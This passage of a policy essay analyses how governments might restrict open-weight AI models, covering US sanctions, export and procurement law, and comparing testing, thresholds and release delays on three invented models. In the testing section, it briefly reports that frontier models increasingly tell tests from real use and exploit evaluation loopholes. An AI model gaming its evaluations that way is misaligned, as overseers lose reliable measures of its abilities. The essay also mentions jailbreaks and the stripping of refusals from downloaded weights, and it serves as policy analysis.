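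None of this affects published models, though it may affect their successors. Under the November rule, suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Suppose each is only as fast as an H100, 16 of which take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. Repeating the training run of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would then take

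4 × 10^24 / ((330/16) × 10^22) ≈ 19 weeks

and less with newer chips. So a Chinese company could stay below the limit and still train a model like R1, which is far behind the frontier of late 2026. A much larger training run would take years.

### Emergency powers and sanctions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 allows the president to restrict dealings with foreign countries and companies after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. It applies to people and companies under American jurisdiction. If the president sanctioned Moonshot, American companies could no longer pay to use K3 through Moonshot's own service, and banks would block the payments.

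The act doesn't let the president restrict the import or export of "informational materials". Congress added this exception in 1988 and extended it to any format in 1994. In 2020, two federal courts relied on it to block parts of Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog traces the exception to the First Amendment, which protects free speech and access to information.

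A finished, freely published weights file seems to fit the exception better than a paid service does. The government could argue that people use weights to run a machine, not to learn something. No court appears to have decided the question.

Sanctions work by cutting off transactions, but people can download K3 from a copy hosted by someone else without paying Moonshot. The government might argue that Moonshot keeps a legal interest in every copy through its licence, but that would be harder to argue for a derivative that an American company built and runs itself. Most banks and large companies would probably avoid both K3 and its derivatives rather than test the argument.

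### Export controls

Export controls restrict what Americans send abroad. Cremean (2026) defines them as federal rules on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), says the government probably relied on this when it restricted Fable 5 in June.

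Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, so Just Security finds it puzzling to use them against a Chinese model that Americans download. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would require its American suppliers to get a licence before sending it chips, software or technical data. The listing itself would not stop downloads, but hosts might drop K3 if they needed to exchange technical data with Moonshot or feared further penalties.

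The export rules also exempt published software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts the Biden administration's exclusion of open weights, which followed the same principle. Without that exclusion, American developers would have to check who downloads their models. An earlier Just Security article argues that such checks would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. The checks would also have no effect on a Chinese developer that publishes from China.

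### Import and supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in information technology from countries it classifies as foreign adversaries. A prohibition binds sellers and, if the department writes it that way, American buyers. In 2024 the department used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. People who already had the software could keep it, but Kaspersky had to stop updating it, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

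A downloaded model needs no updates from its developer, so K3 would do the same work a year after a ban as on the day before. The supply-chain powers rest largely on IEEPA, so its exception for informational materials probably applies to them too.

For stolen technology, Just Security recommends a complaint to the International Trade Commission, which can keep products that infringe American patents, copyrights or trade secrets out of the country. This route has the advantage of requiring Anthropic to prove its case. But a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical articles and not data sent electronically, so the commission could block a shipment of hard drives containing K3 but could not stop people from downloading it.

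Congress could write a new law without the exception for informational materials, as Hawley's bill tried to do for imports of Chinese AI. The law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad. That precedent would help someone who downloads K3 only if weights count as speech. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that they generally don't, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine.

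The Supreme Court did uphold a later law against TikTok that Congress passed in 2024, mainly because the app could give China access to data on many millions of Americans. That reasoning might support a ban on Moonshot's hosted service, which receives its customers' prompts, but it would hardly support a ban on weights that run on a computer in the United States and send nothing to China.

### Procurement bans

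The government has the most freedom over its own purchases. A procurement ban applies to agencies and their contractors, and companies have no general right to sell the government software built on a Chinese model. In June, the Pentagon added Alibaba and other companies to its list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*, 2026), but that list does not bar private businesses from using their models.

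Two proposals from the autumn would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Pentagon and names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Neither had become law by early December.

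Section 1651 also covers models substantially derived from a listed one by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. That would make it harder to sell K3 under another name, but the section could also cover an American model trained partly on answers from Qwen. It is unclear how many of those answers would make the model "substantially derived".

Even a simple rule against Chinese models depends on officials knowing which models they run, and they would often have to take the vendor's word for it. An agency that had a product's weights could compare them with K3's and would probably recognise a lightly altered copy. It could not make that comparison if the vendor offered only an online service, because it would see the model's answers but not its weights.

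These procurement bans could also affect private customers. A company that sells the same product to hospitals and the Pentagon may prefer to build it on one permitted model rather than maintain two versions. Zhou expects this effect among contractors and in regulated industries. The bans would change little for a start-up with no government customers.

### Pressure on hosts and business users

The government might not need a formal ban. One of Axios' sources described a "slower and more durable" approach that combines procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. It formally binds nobody, but large hosts have government contracts to lose and can't easily hide which models they offer. The proposed liability order would have had more legal force. A host that had to guarantee a model's security and pay for any breach would probably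 drop the model, since nobody can rule out every flaw in a model with trillions of parameters.

The First Amendment also limits such pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. A host could rely on that ruling if a court accepted that publishing weights is speech and the official had made a threat rather than given advice. A security advisory that only describes a model's flaws would probably be lawful.

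Pressure on a few large hosts would make K3 harder to find, but others would still have copies. A platform can block an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so someone could alter the model imperceptibly and upload it again. The platform could compare the weights instead, but it would have to check every large upload and decide how similar to K3 a derivative may be. Foreign platforms might not check at all.

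### Who would obey

The main objection to every version of the ban is that law-abiding companies would obey it while attackers downloaded the model elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* concluded that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. A gang that breaks into company networks already risks prison, so a fine for using a banned model would hardly deter it.

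A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let V be the value of lawful use of a model and H the harm from its misuse. If a ban ended 90% of the lawful use and 10% of the misuse, it would be worthwhile only if

0.1H > 0.9V, or H > 9V

The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the ban would have to prevent a much larger share of misuse than this, or the harm would have to be very large, as it could be with biological weapons.

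A ban would affect some casual attackers, who often use whatever is convenient. A teenager who rents K3 from an American host might give up if the host removed it, or he might switch to a host abroad that keeps fewer records and ignores American police. Stout argues that policymakers should recognise that the companies providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse. A ban that drove those companies out of the business would lose that advantage.

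The objection is much weaker if the aim is to reduce American dependence on Chinese technology, because law-abiding businesses are then the intended target. A ban might also deter distillation a little by depriving Moonshot of American customers, although Moonshot would keep its customers in China and elsewhere and had already given the weights away.

### How visible is the hardware?

Supporters of restrictions can reply that although anyone can copy K3, few people own the hardware to run it. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints. Such controls seem best suited to the largest models, which need data-centre chips.

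K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding them takes

1,400 / 80 = 17.5

or 18 chips, before counting the memory needed to process requests. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, that comes to some $560,000. Few private individuals have such a machine, and a company that serves K3 to thousands of customers needs many more chips. It also has to advertise. The government could easily find it.

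An attacker needs only one running copy, though, and can rent the chips. If chips rent for $3 an hour each, the 18 needed for one copy cost $54 an hour, and the order looks like any small AI company's. Cloud companies could inspect what their customers run, but they would have to search the data of thousands of lawful businesses. An attacker who can accept slower answers could also keep part of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper. The November chip rule doesn't address any of this, since its limit of about 330 chips is enough to run 18 copies of K3.

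The argument from hardware gets weaker as models get smaller. GLM-5.2 would need about five H100s at the same compression, and a model with 7 billion parameters fits on a phone. A ban that relied on visible hardware could therefore be enforced against businesses running the largest models, but hardly against small models, most of which are far behind the frontier.

The best way to stop a dangerous model is to keep its developer from publishing it. For Moonshot, the government with that power is China's. According to Uren, Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI in July, including open-weight models. Such restrictions could prevent a release that no American ban could undo. The United States could try to negotiate for them, but it would then rely on a rival government to decide which models are too dangerous.

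### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The American government has tried to control the spread of software before. In the early 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition, and for most of the decade companies could generally export only weak versions. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values, few enough for a French researcher to find one in eight days in 1995 by trying them.

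The controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later exported its source code legally as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. American companies had to sell foreign customers an inferior product. A ban on K3 would likewise put most of the burden on lawful businesses while the software remained available elsewhere.

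The blogger polispandit argues in *Banning What Beats Us* that the 1990s dispute over encryption export controls is the closest legal precedent for controlling published weights, because a federal court ruled that source code is speech and the government backed down. The precedent is less firm than that. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1999 but then withdrew its own decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in 2000, before a final judgment. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left room for regulation on national security grounds. The government also backed down partly because of pressure from companies that were losing foreign sales.

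The analogy fails in other ways too. The encryption rules restricted exports, whereas the 2026 proposals would mostly have restricted what Americans could import and use. Rozenshtein doesn't think the rulings on code extend to weights, because programmers can read source code and learn from it. PGP's code fitted into a few books, but K3's compressed weights would fill about 900 million pages, at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page.

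The most important difference between encryption and AI models is what it takes to make them. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, so controls on American software could not stop foreigners from producing their own. Training a model like K3 takes a large number of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies control much of their supply. Chip controls might therefore slow down future models, even though no similar control could have slowed down encryption. The comparison still holds fairly well for a small model that people have already downloaded, because the file is easy to copy and runs on an ordinary computer.

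## Which rules restrict dangerous models and leave the rest free?

Testing a model's capabilities before its weights are published comes closest to separating dangerous models from harmless ones. But testing is expensive, so legislators often use substitutes that are easier to check, such as training compute, the developer's revenue or a place in a ranking.

Three invented open-weight models make the designs easier to compare:

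- Mammoth is large and weak. It has 2.5 trillion parameters, uses 400 billion of them for each token and trained on 50 trillion tokens, which makes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The training went badly, and dozens of free models do better at everything. Its developer has $2 billion in annual revenue.
- Wasp is small and dangerous. It has 30 billion parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, or 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It is unremarkable at most things, but it builds software exploits better than any earlier open-weight model and as well as the best closed model of six months ago. Its developer is a start-up with $20 million in revenue.
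- Scribe is a derivative. Two doctors fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of medical notes, which took about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

A good rule would leave Mammoth and Scribe alone and deal with Wasp before its weights are public.

### Testing models before release

Under a capability threshold, testers remove the finished model's refusals, train it further for hacking or biology, connect it to tools and measure the most it can do. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss. The same test can apply to closed models, as Anthropic has proposed, but with a more lenient pass mark, since their developers keep control of the weights.

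Measuring refusals would be cheaper but would test the wrong thing. According to the Manhattan Institute, CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. But an attacker who has the weights can remove the refusals from either kind of model.

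Tse and colleagues also want testers to have full access to a model's internals and to try other ways of altering it, such as editing its weights or merging it with another model. They want the affected tests repeated whenever the developer materially changes the training data, architecture, tools or form of release.

Testing a base model for the worst case also covers most of its derivatives. If skilled testers with a large budget can't make the model dangerous, two doctors with a billion tokens of medical notes almost certainly haven't either. A regulator could therefore exempt any derivative whose makers put in less effort than the testers did. Scribe would easily qualify if someone had tested Llama 3.1 this way. The exemption would be unsafe if the testers had only run the model as released.

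Developers know their models best, but they want to publish them, which gives them a reason to judge them leniently. Government institutes such as CAISI and AISI are more independent but have limited staff. Private auditors are a third option. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI would license private auditors, and the largest developers would have to hire one. An auditor who depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to fail its model. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that wasn't independent, but the draft also protects auditors from claims over losses caused by models they audited, which removes one reason to be careful.

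Cost decides whether a test works as a ban. A developer won't publish if

T > v

where T is the cost of the test and v is what the release is worth to the developer. A large company may easily accept a test that costs $500,000. For someone who fine-tunes a model and gives it away, v in money is close to zero, so even a $10,000 test would normally end the project. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Testing each of them at that price would cost about $1.5 billion.

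A short screening test would avoid most of this. Suppose everyone takes a test costing s, and only the fraction f that shows unusual skill at something dangerous goes on to the full test. The average cost is

s + f × T

To illustrate with invented figures, if screening cost $200, a full test cost $500,000 and one model in a thousand needed the full test, the average cost per model would be $700. The government could pay for the screening and charge only large companies for the full test. Mammoth would pass the screening because many free models are better at hacking. Wasp would need the full test, which its developer might be unable to afford, so public funding matters most for small developers with capable models.

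The screening has to test each dangerous skill separately, since Wasp would look harmless on a general index. Full tests can also miss dangers because, as Tse and colleagues note, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An American law also can't make a Chinese developer wait for test results before publishing a model from China.

### Tiers by distance from the frontier

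Tse and colleagues propose a voluntary framework that bases the amount of testing a model needs on how it compares with the best closed models. Open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. Models level with the frontier would take standardised tests. Those well below it would need only simplified evaluation, with the community and industry governing themselves.

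This spares most lagging models and leaves testers more time to examine new abilities. But legislators would need to put a number on "well below", and the right number may depend on the skill. GLM-5.3, for example, trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months on cyber tasks, but Epoch AI found that the model could still build one-click exploits for six releases of Firefox.

The same framework also sorts models into three zones according to danger:

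- In the green zone, developers publish the weights in full. The risk has to be broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or trained for malicious purposes.
- In the yellow zone, they release in stages or to approved users, or offer the model as a service while they consider publishing the weights.
- In the red zone, they suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong here, only measures by others, such as hosting platforms, remain.

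The zones depend on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish now may become acceptable later if defences improve. This is close to an absolute rule, except that the danger level, D, changes when society's defences change rather than when a company releases a better model.

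The tiers and zones can work together if a model's tier determines how thoroughly to test it and its zone determines whether to publish it. But simplified tests may not be thorough enough to put a dangerous model that lags the frontier in the right zone. They could miss the danger of Wasp, for example, which is six months behind at building exploits and further behind at everything else.

Comparing each model with the best *open-weight* model in each dangerous skill would mostly close this gap. Wasp would get the full test because no earlier downloadable model was as good at building exploits. Mammoth would get the simplified test. This comparison fits marginal risk better, since an attacker without the new model would use the free ones already in circulation. It would still miss a model that was no more capable than existing ones but far cheaper to run, so a regulator would also need to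 check running costs.

### The developer's revenue

The draft Great American AI Act would place its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of model weights and decisions about deployment. Auditors would check whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

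The draft would not exempt small companies completely. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes one duty as applying to "frontier developers" in general. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its intended use, its restrictions, their risk assessments and what they did to reduce the risks. So a small company might have to describe its model's dangers without having to hire anyone to check the description.

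Revenue is easy to measure, and the threshold protects students, universities and most start-ups from audit fees. Revenue also gives some indication of who can train the strongest models, because frontier training runs are expensive. But it is a poor guide to danger. Mammoth's developer would have to pay for audits if Mammoth counted as a frontier model, which it might under a definition based on compute, while Wasp's developer could publish the best free exploit-building model in the world without any outside audit. If a larger company bought the start-up before release, the duties would apply to the same model.

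States could not easily fill the gap. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically target AI model development. General liability rules and state laws on AI use would remain, but these mostly apply only once someone has been harmed or a model is in use.

Revenue would work better as a way to decide who pays for testing. Every model that showed an unusual dangerous skill in screening would get the full test, whatever its developer's revenue. Large companies would pay for their own tests, and the government would pay for the others.

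### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and business customers if they publish the weights, describe the architecture and use a free licence. These developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Some well-known open-weight models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit commercial use or require very large companies to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licence has the second restriction.

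The exemption normally ends at 10^25 FLOP, where the Act's presumption of systemic risk begins. The developer may still publish the weights. Tse and colleagues summarise its duties as testing the model, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. Some of these duties suit closed models better. Protecting weights from theft achieves nothing once anyone can download them, and a developer will usually learn of incidents involving a downloaded copy only if somebody reports them.

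Mammoth's developer would have these duties unless it rebutted the presumption, and Mammoth's poor results would be good evidence for a rebuttal. Wasp used about half the threshold, so its developer would have only the light duties at first. The Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact match those of the largest models. But a model that is exceptional only at hacking might not qualify, and even if it did, the Commission might designate it only after its weights were public.

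The Act handles derivatives well. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only after significantly changing its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use a third of the original training compute as a rough test. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is

(3.6 × 10^25) / 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

or about 5,000 times what Scribe's makers used. The weakness is that a much smaller amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards or bring out a dangerous skill. The guidelines therefore make most sense where someone has already tested the base model's worst case.

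### A line that follows the best open-weight model

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained an unusual answer to the problem of outdated thresholds. It required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models to any country. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes who was exempt:

- Published weights were outside the control altogether, however powerful the model.
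- Closed models were exempt below 10^26 operations of training compute, and above that line if the most powerful published model had used more compute.
- A company that privately trained a published model further was exempt if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training compute, whichever was higher.

If C is a closed model's training compute and C_open is that of the largest published model, the rule controlled the closed model roughly when

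C ≥ 10^26 and C > C_open

This puts the idea of marginal risk into law. Keeping a closed model from foreign buyers achieves little if they can download an equally good one. The threshold would also have risen as open-weight developers caught up, without Congress or the Commerce Department having to revise it.

Measuring power by compute weakens the idea somewhat. If Mammoth's developer published it, C_open would become 1.2 × 10^26, and every closed model below that would be exempt from the control, including many far better than Mammoth. Publishing Wasp would not change C_open, even though it would give everyone an excellent exploit-builder. Comparing models on tests of particular skills would have been better, though there would be more argument about which tests to use.

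The rule's security guidelines for data centres also exempt open weights, as they do not prevent the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls the control "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions. That criticism is fair if the aim was to limit what foreign users can get. But the control could still have covered the sale or transfer of the strongest closed weights once companies trained models above its threshold, as xAI did with Grok 4 later in 2025.

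The design was never tested in practice. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded it and noted that it had never been enforced. The rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

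A future law could apply the same idea to open-weight releases. It would exempt any model that is no better at dangerous tasks than one people can already download, and require tests for the others. The exempt group would grow with each release, so lawmakers would need a fixed reference to prevent many small increases in dangerous capability from adding up to a large one.

### China's draft export controls

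China's government turned its summer discussions about export restrictions into a draft on 16 October 2026. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that the commerce and science ministries want to require a licence to export the weights and private core technology of a large model that meets any one of three criteria:

- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading level", which the draft explains as a place in the world's top ten.

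No released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by 20 October. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 exceeded 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Neither size criterion would therefore have covered GLM-5.3, although it could already build complete exploits.

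The draft's top-ten ranking might cover a dangerous model, but it could also cover much weaker ones. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, but doesn't name a ranking body. A cheap, popular model could reach the top ten for usage while being far less capable than the leading models. Even a high safety score could help bring a model under the restrictions. ChinaTalk notes that rankings often disagree because they use different tests and methods.

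Mammoth would need a licence under both size criteria if a Chinese company had made it. Its developer chose the parameter count, so it could have avoided that limit by building a version with 1.9 trillion parameters. Wasp would need a licence only if officials accepted a ranking for hacking ability. Scribe would not need one.

The rule for frontier models seems mainly intended to protect Chinese technology, so it would be unfair to judge it only as a safety measure. A large model with a valuable design may be worth protecting even if it is harmless. But the draft combines several proxies with "or", so it covers any model that meets one of them. Each criterion a government adds this way can bring in more harmless models, and a dangerous model that meets none of them is still not covered.

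The draft also gives developers an incentive to release large models before the rule becomes final, because technology that is already public, including published weights, would be exempt. Any government that announces controls on future weights has this problem. It could temporarily pause releases of the models concerned, but a broad pause would stop harmless releases too.

The one-month public consultation ended in mid-November. The licence requirement depends on the final version of the catalogue, but companies had to start registering covered exports as soon as the draft came out. It isn't clear how either duty applies to open weights. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

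### Releasing models after a delay

A government could also use the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability to prepare society for it. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, proposed this in 2025, calling these periods "adaptation buffers". She argued that trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading becomes harder and more intrusive as they get cheaper.

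Here is how that might work for hacking. A closed model shows that it can find and exploit flaws in common software. Its developer gives it to the people who maintain that software, they fix as many flaws as they can, and open-weight models with the same ability arrive some months later. If defenders need P months and open-weight models naturally lag by L months, a regulator would have to ask for an extra delay of only

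max(0, P − L)

months. If defenders needed nine months to prepare for exploits of the kind Wasp can build, Wasp would have to wait three more months, because closed models have been able to build them for six. Most lagging models wouldn't have to wait at all.

Some defenders got a head start like this in 2026 without a legal delay. Anthropic gave them access to Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3 came out in August with similar exploit-building abilities. The Firefox results suggest that four months was too short, or that patching flaws one by one isn't enough. Epoch AI estimated that the exploits cost roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla can make such attacks harder, for future models too, by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

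In biology, P could be several years. With P at 36 months and L at six, the extra delay would be 30 months. Few companies would pay to train a model they couldn't publish for that long, so the delay would in effect be a ban. It might still be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but the government should then defend it as a ban.

A delay also depends on somebody noticing the capability early. If a company uses a closed model secretly for several months, defenders lose that time. This is a good reason to test closed models even if open weights are the main worry. A fixed delay, such as one year for every model, would hold back Mammoth's and Scribe's successors for no reason, and would allow the release of Wasp's whether or not anyone had prepared.

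The Manhattan Institute proposes that labs release capable open-weight models after a delay, in return for legal protection. The protection is an antitrust safe harbour, which the leading American labs want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, labs would qualify by committing to a predictable release schedule, with each model published once it passes an independent risk evaluation. This would increase the supply of open models that lag the frontier. Developers could plan around the next American release instead of waiting for a company to decide to publish one.

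The institute wants models strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and not so revealing that they give away the labs' technology. In the notation used for danger levels, the model's capability c would have to satisfy

c_China < c < D

where c_China is the best Chinese open-weight model, and c would also have to stay below the level at which publication gives away too much. The institute believes that there is room between these limits, though perhaps not much. There would be none if a Chinese developer published a model above D. An American model of the same ability would then add little risk, so the evaluation should consider what people can already download. The plan would also not stop anyone outside the agreement, such as Wasp's developer, from publishing a dangerous model.

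### The case against keeping open models behind

All of these designs accept, to some degree, that open-weight models may have to trail closed ones. Ben Brooks, a former policy head at the open-model company Stability AI, objects to this in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He observes that it was becoming the norm for companies to publish older capabilities and sell the newest ones. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the frontier, and released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later.

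Brooks fears a "digital feudalism" in which everyone who needs the best AI has to rent it from a few companies. Customers could not inspect the model for hidden flaws, adapt it freely to their own field or be sure their data stays private. He therefore wants governments to permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that milder measures can't reduce.

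He also points out that exemptions for small models create a cliff, where a developer just below the threshold has few duties and one just above it may face liability for whatever strangers do with the weights. This can discourage even harmless improvements to open models. Closed developers can comply more easily because they keep control of their models, so a rule that looks neutral may still favour them.

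Open-weight models already trail closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's general index, so a rule that required a four-month lag would rarely delay anyone. A twelve-month rule would typically make users wait about eight months longer than they do now. A required lag would do the most harm if an open-weight developer was about to overtake the closed companies, because it would then protect them from their strongest competitor.

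Brooks's assessment of the danger is out of date. He wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Since then, Kimi K3 has taken over a simulated company network, and GLM-5.3 has built working exploits. His demand for strong evidence is also harder to accept for model weights than for most technologies, because nobody can recall released weights if they later prove dangerous.

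Brooks's objection is strongest against rules that require open-weight models to lag behind the frontier for the sake of the lag itself. A capability test would let an open-weight model lead the frontier if it passed. He would accept a duty to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the results with CAISI or AISI and document the reasons for releasing the model. He also accepts, in AI Frontiers, that governments may restrict technology designed for unlawful misuse. He and the supporters of testing therefore disagree mainly about what should happen when a useful, general-purpose model fails the test.

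### Three models under seven rules

The table assumes that each rule applies to all three developers and that they all want to publish their weights. The capability test includes a short screening, and the delay lasts until defenders are ready.

| Rule | Mammoth (large, weak) | Wasp (small, dangerous) | Scribe (derivative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | free after screening | full test; restricted if it fails | free if testers have examined the base model |
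| Tiers by distance | simplified testing | unclear; perhaps simplified testing | simplified testing |
| $500 million in revenue | audits, if it counts as a frontier model | no audit; perhaps a public report | probably free |
| EU AI Act | systemic-risk duties, unless rebutted | light duties, unless designated | no systemic-risk duties |
| US Diffusion Rule | free | free | free |
| China's draft | export licence | licence only if a top-ten ranking applies | free |
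| Delay for defences | free | three more months | free |

The size-based rules do worst here. The revenue threshold, the EU's compute threshold and China's size criteria all place more duties on Mammoth's developer than on Wasp's. I chose these models as hard cases, and most real models are less extreme, because large training runs usually produce more capable models. Size can therefore help a government decide whom to contact before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, but size alone shouldn't determine whether someone may publish the model.

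The capability test and the delay give the right answers partly because the example assumes that testers notice Wasp's skill with exploits. If the screening covered only biology, both rules would allow Wasp's release. A government that relies on these rules has to keep updating its tests and have enough staff to run them before a developer loses patience or publishes from another country.
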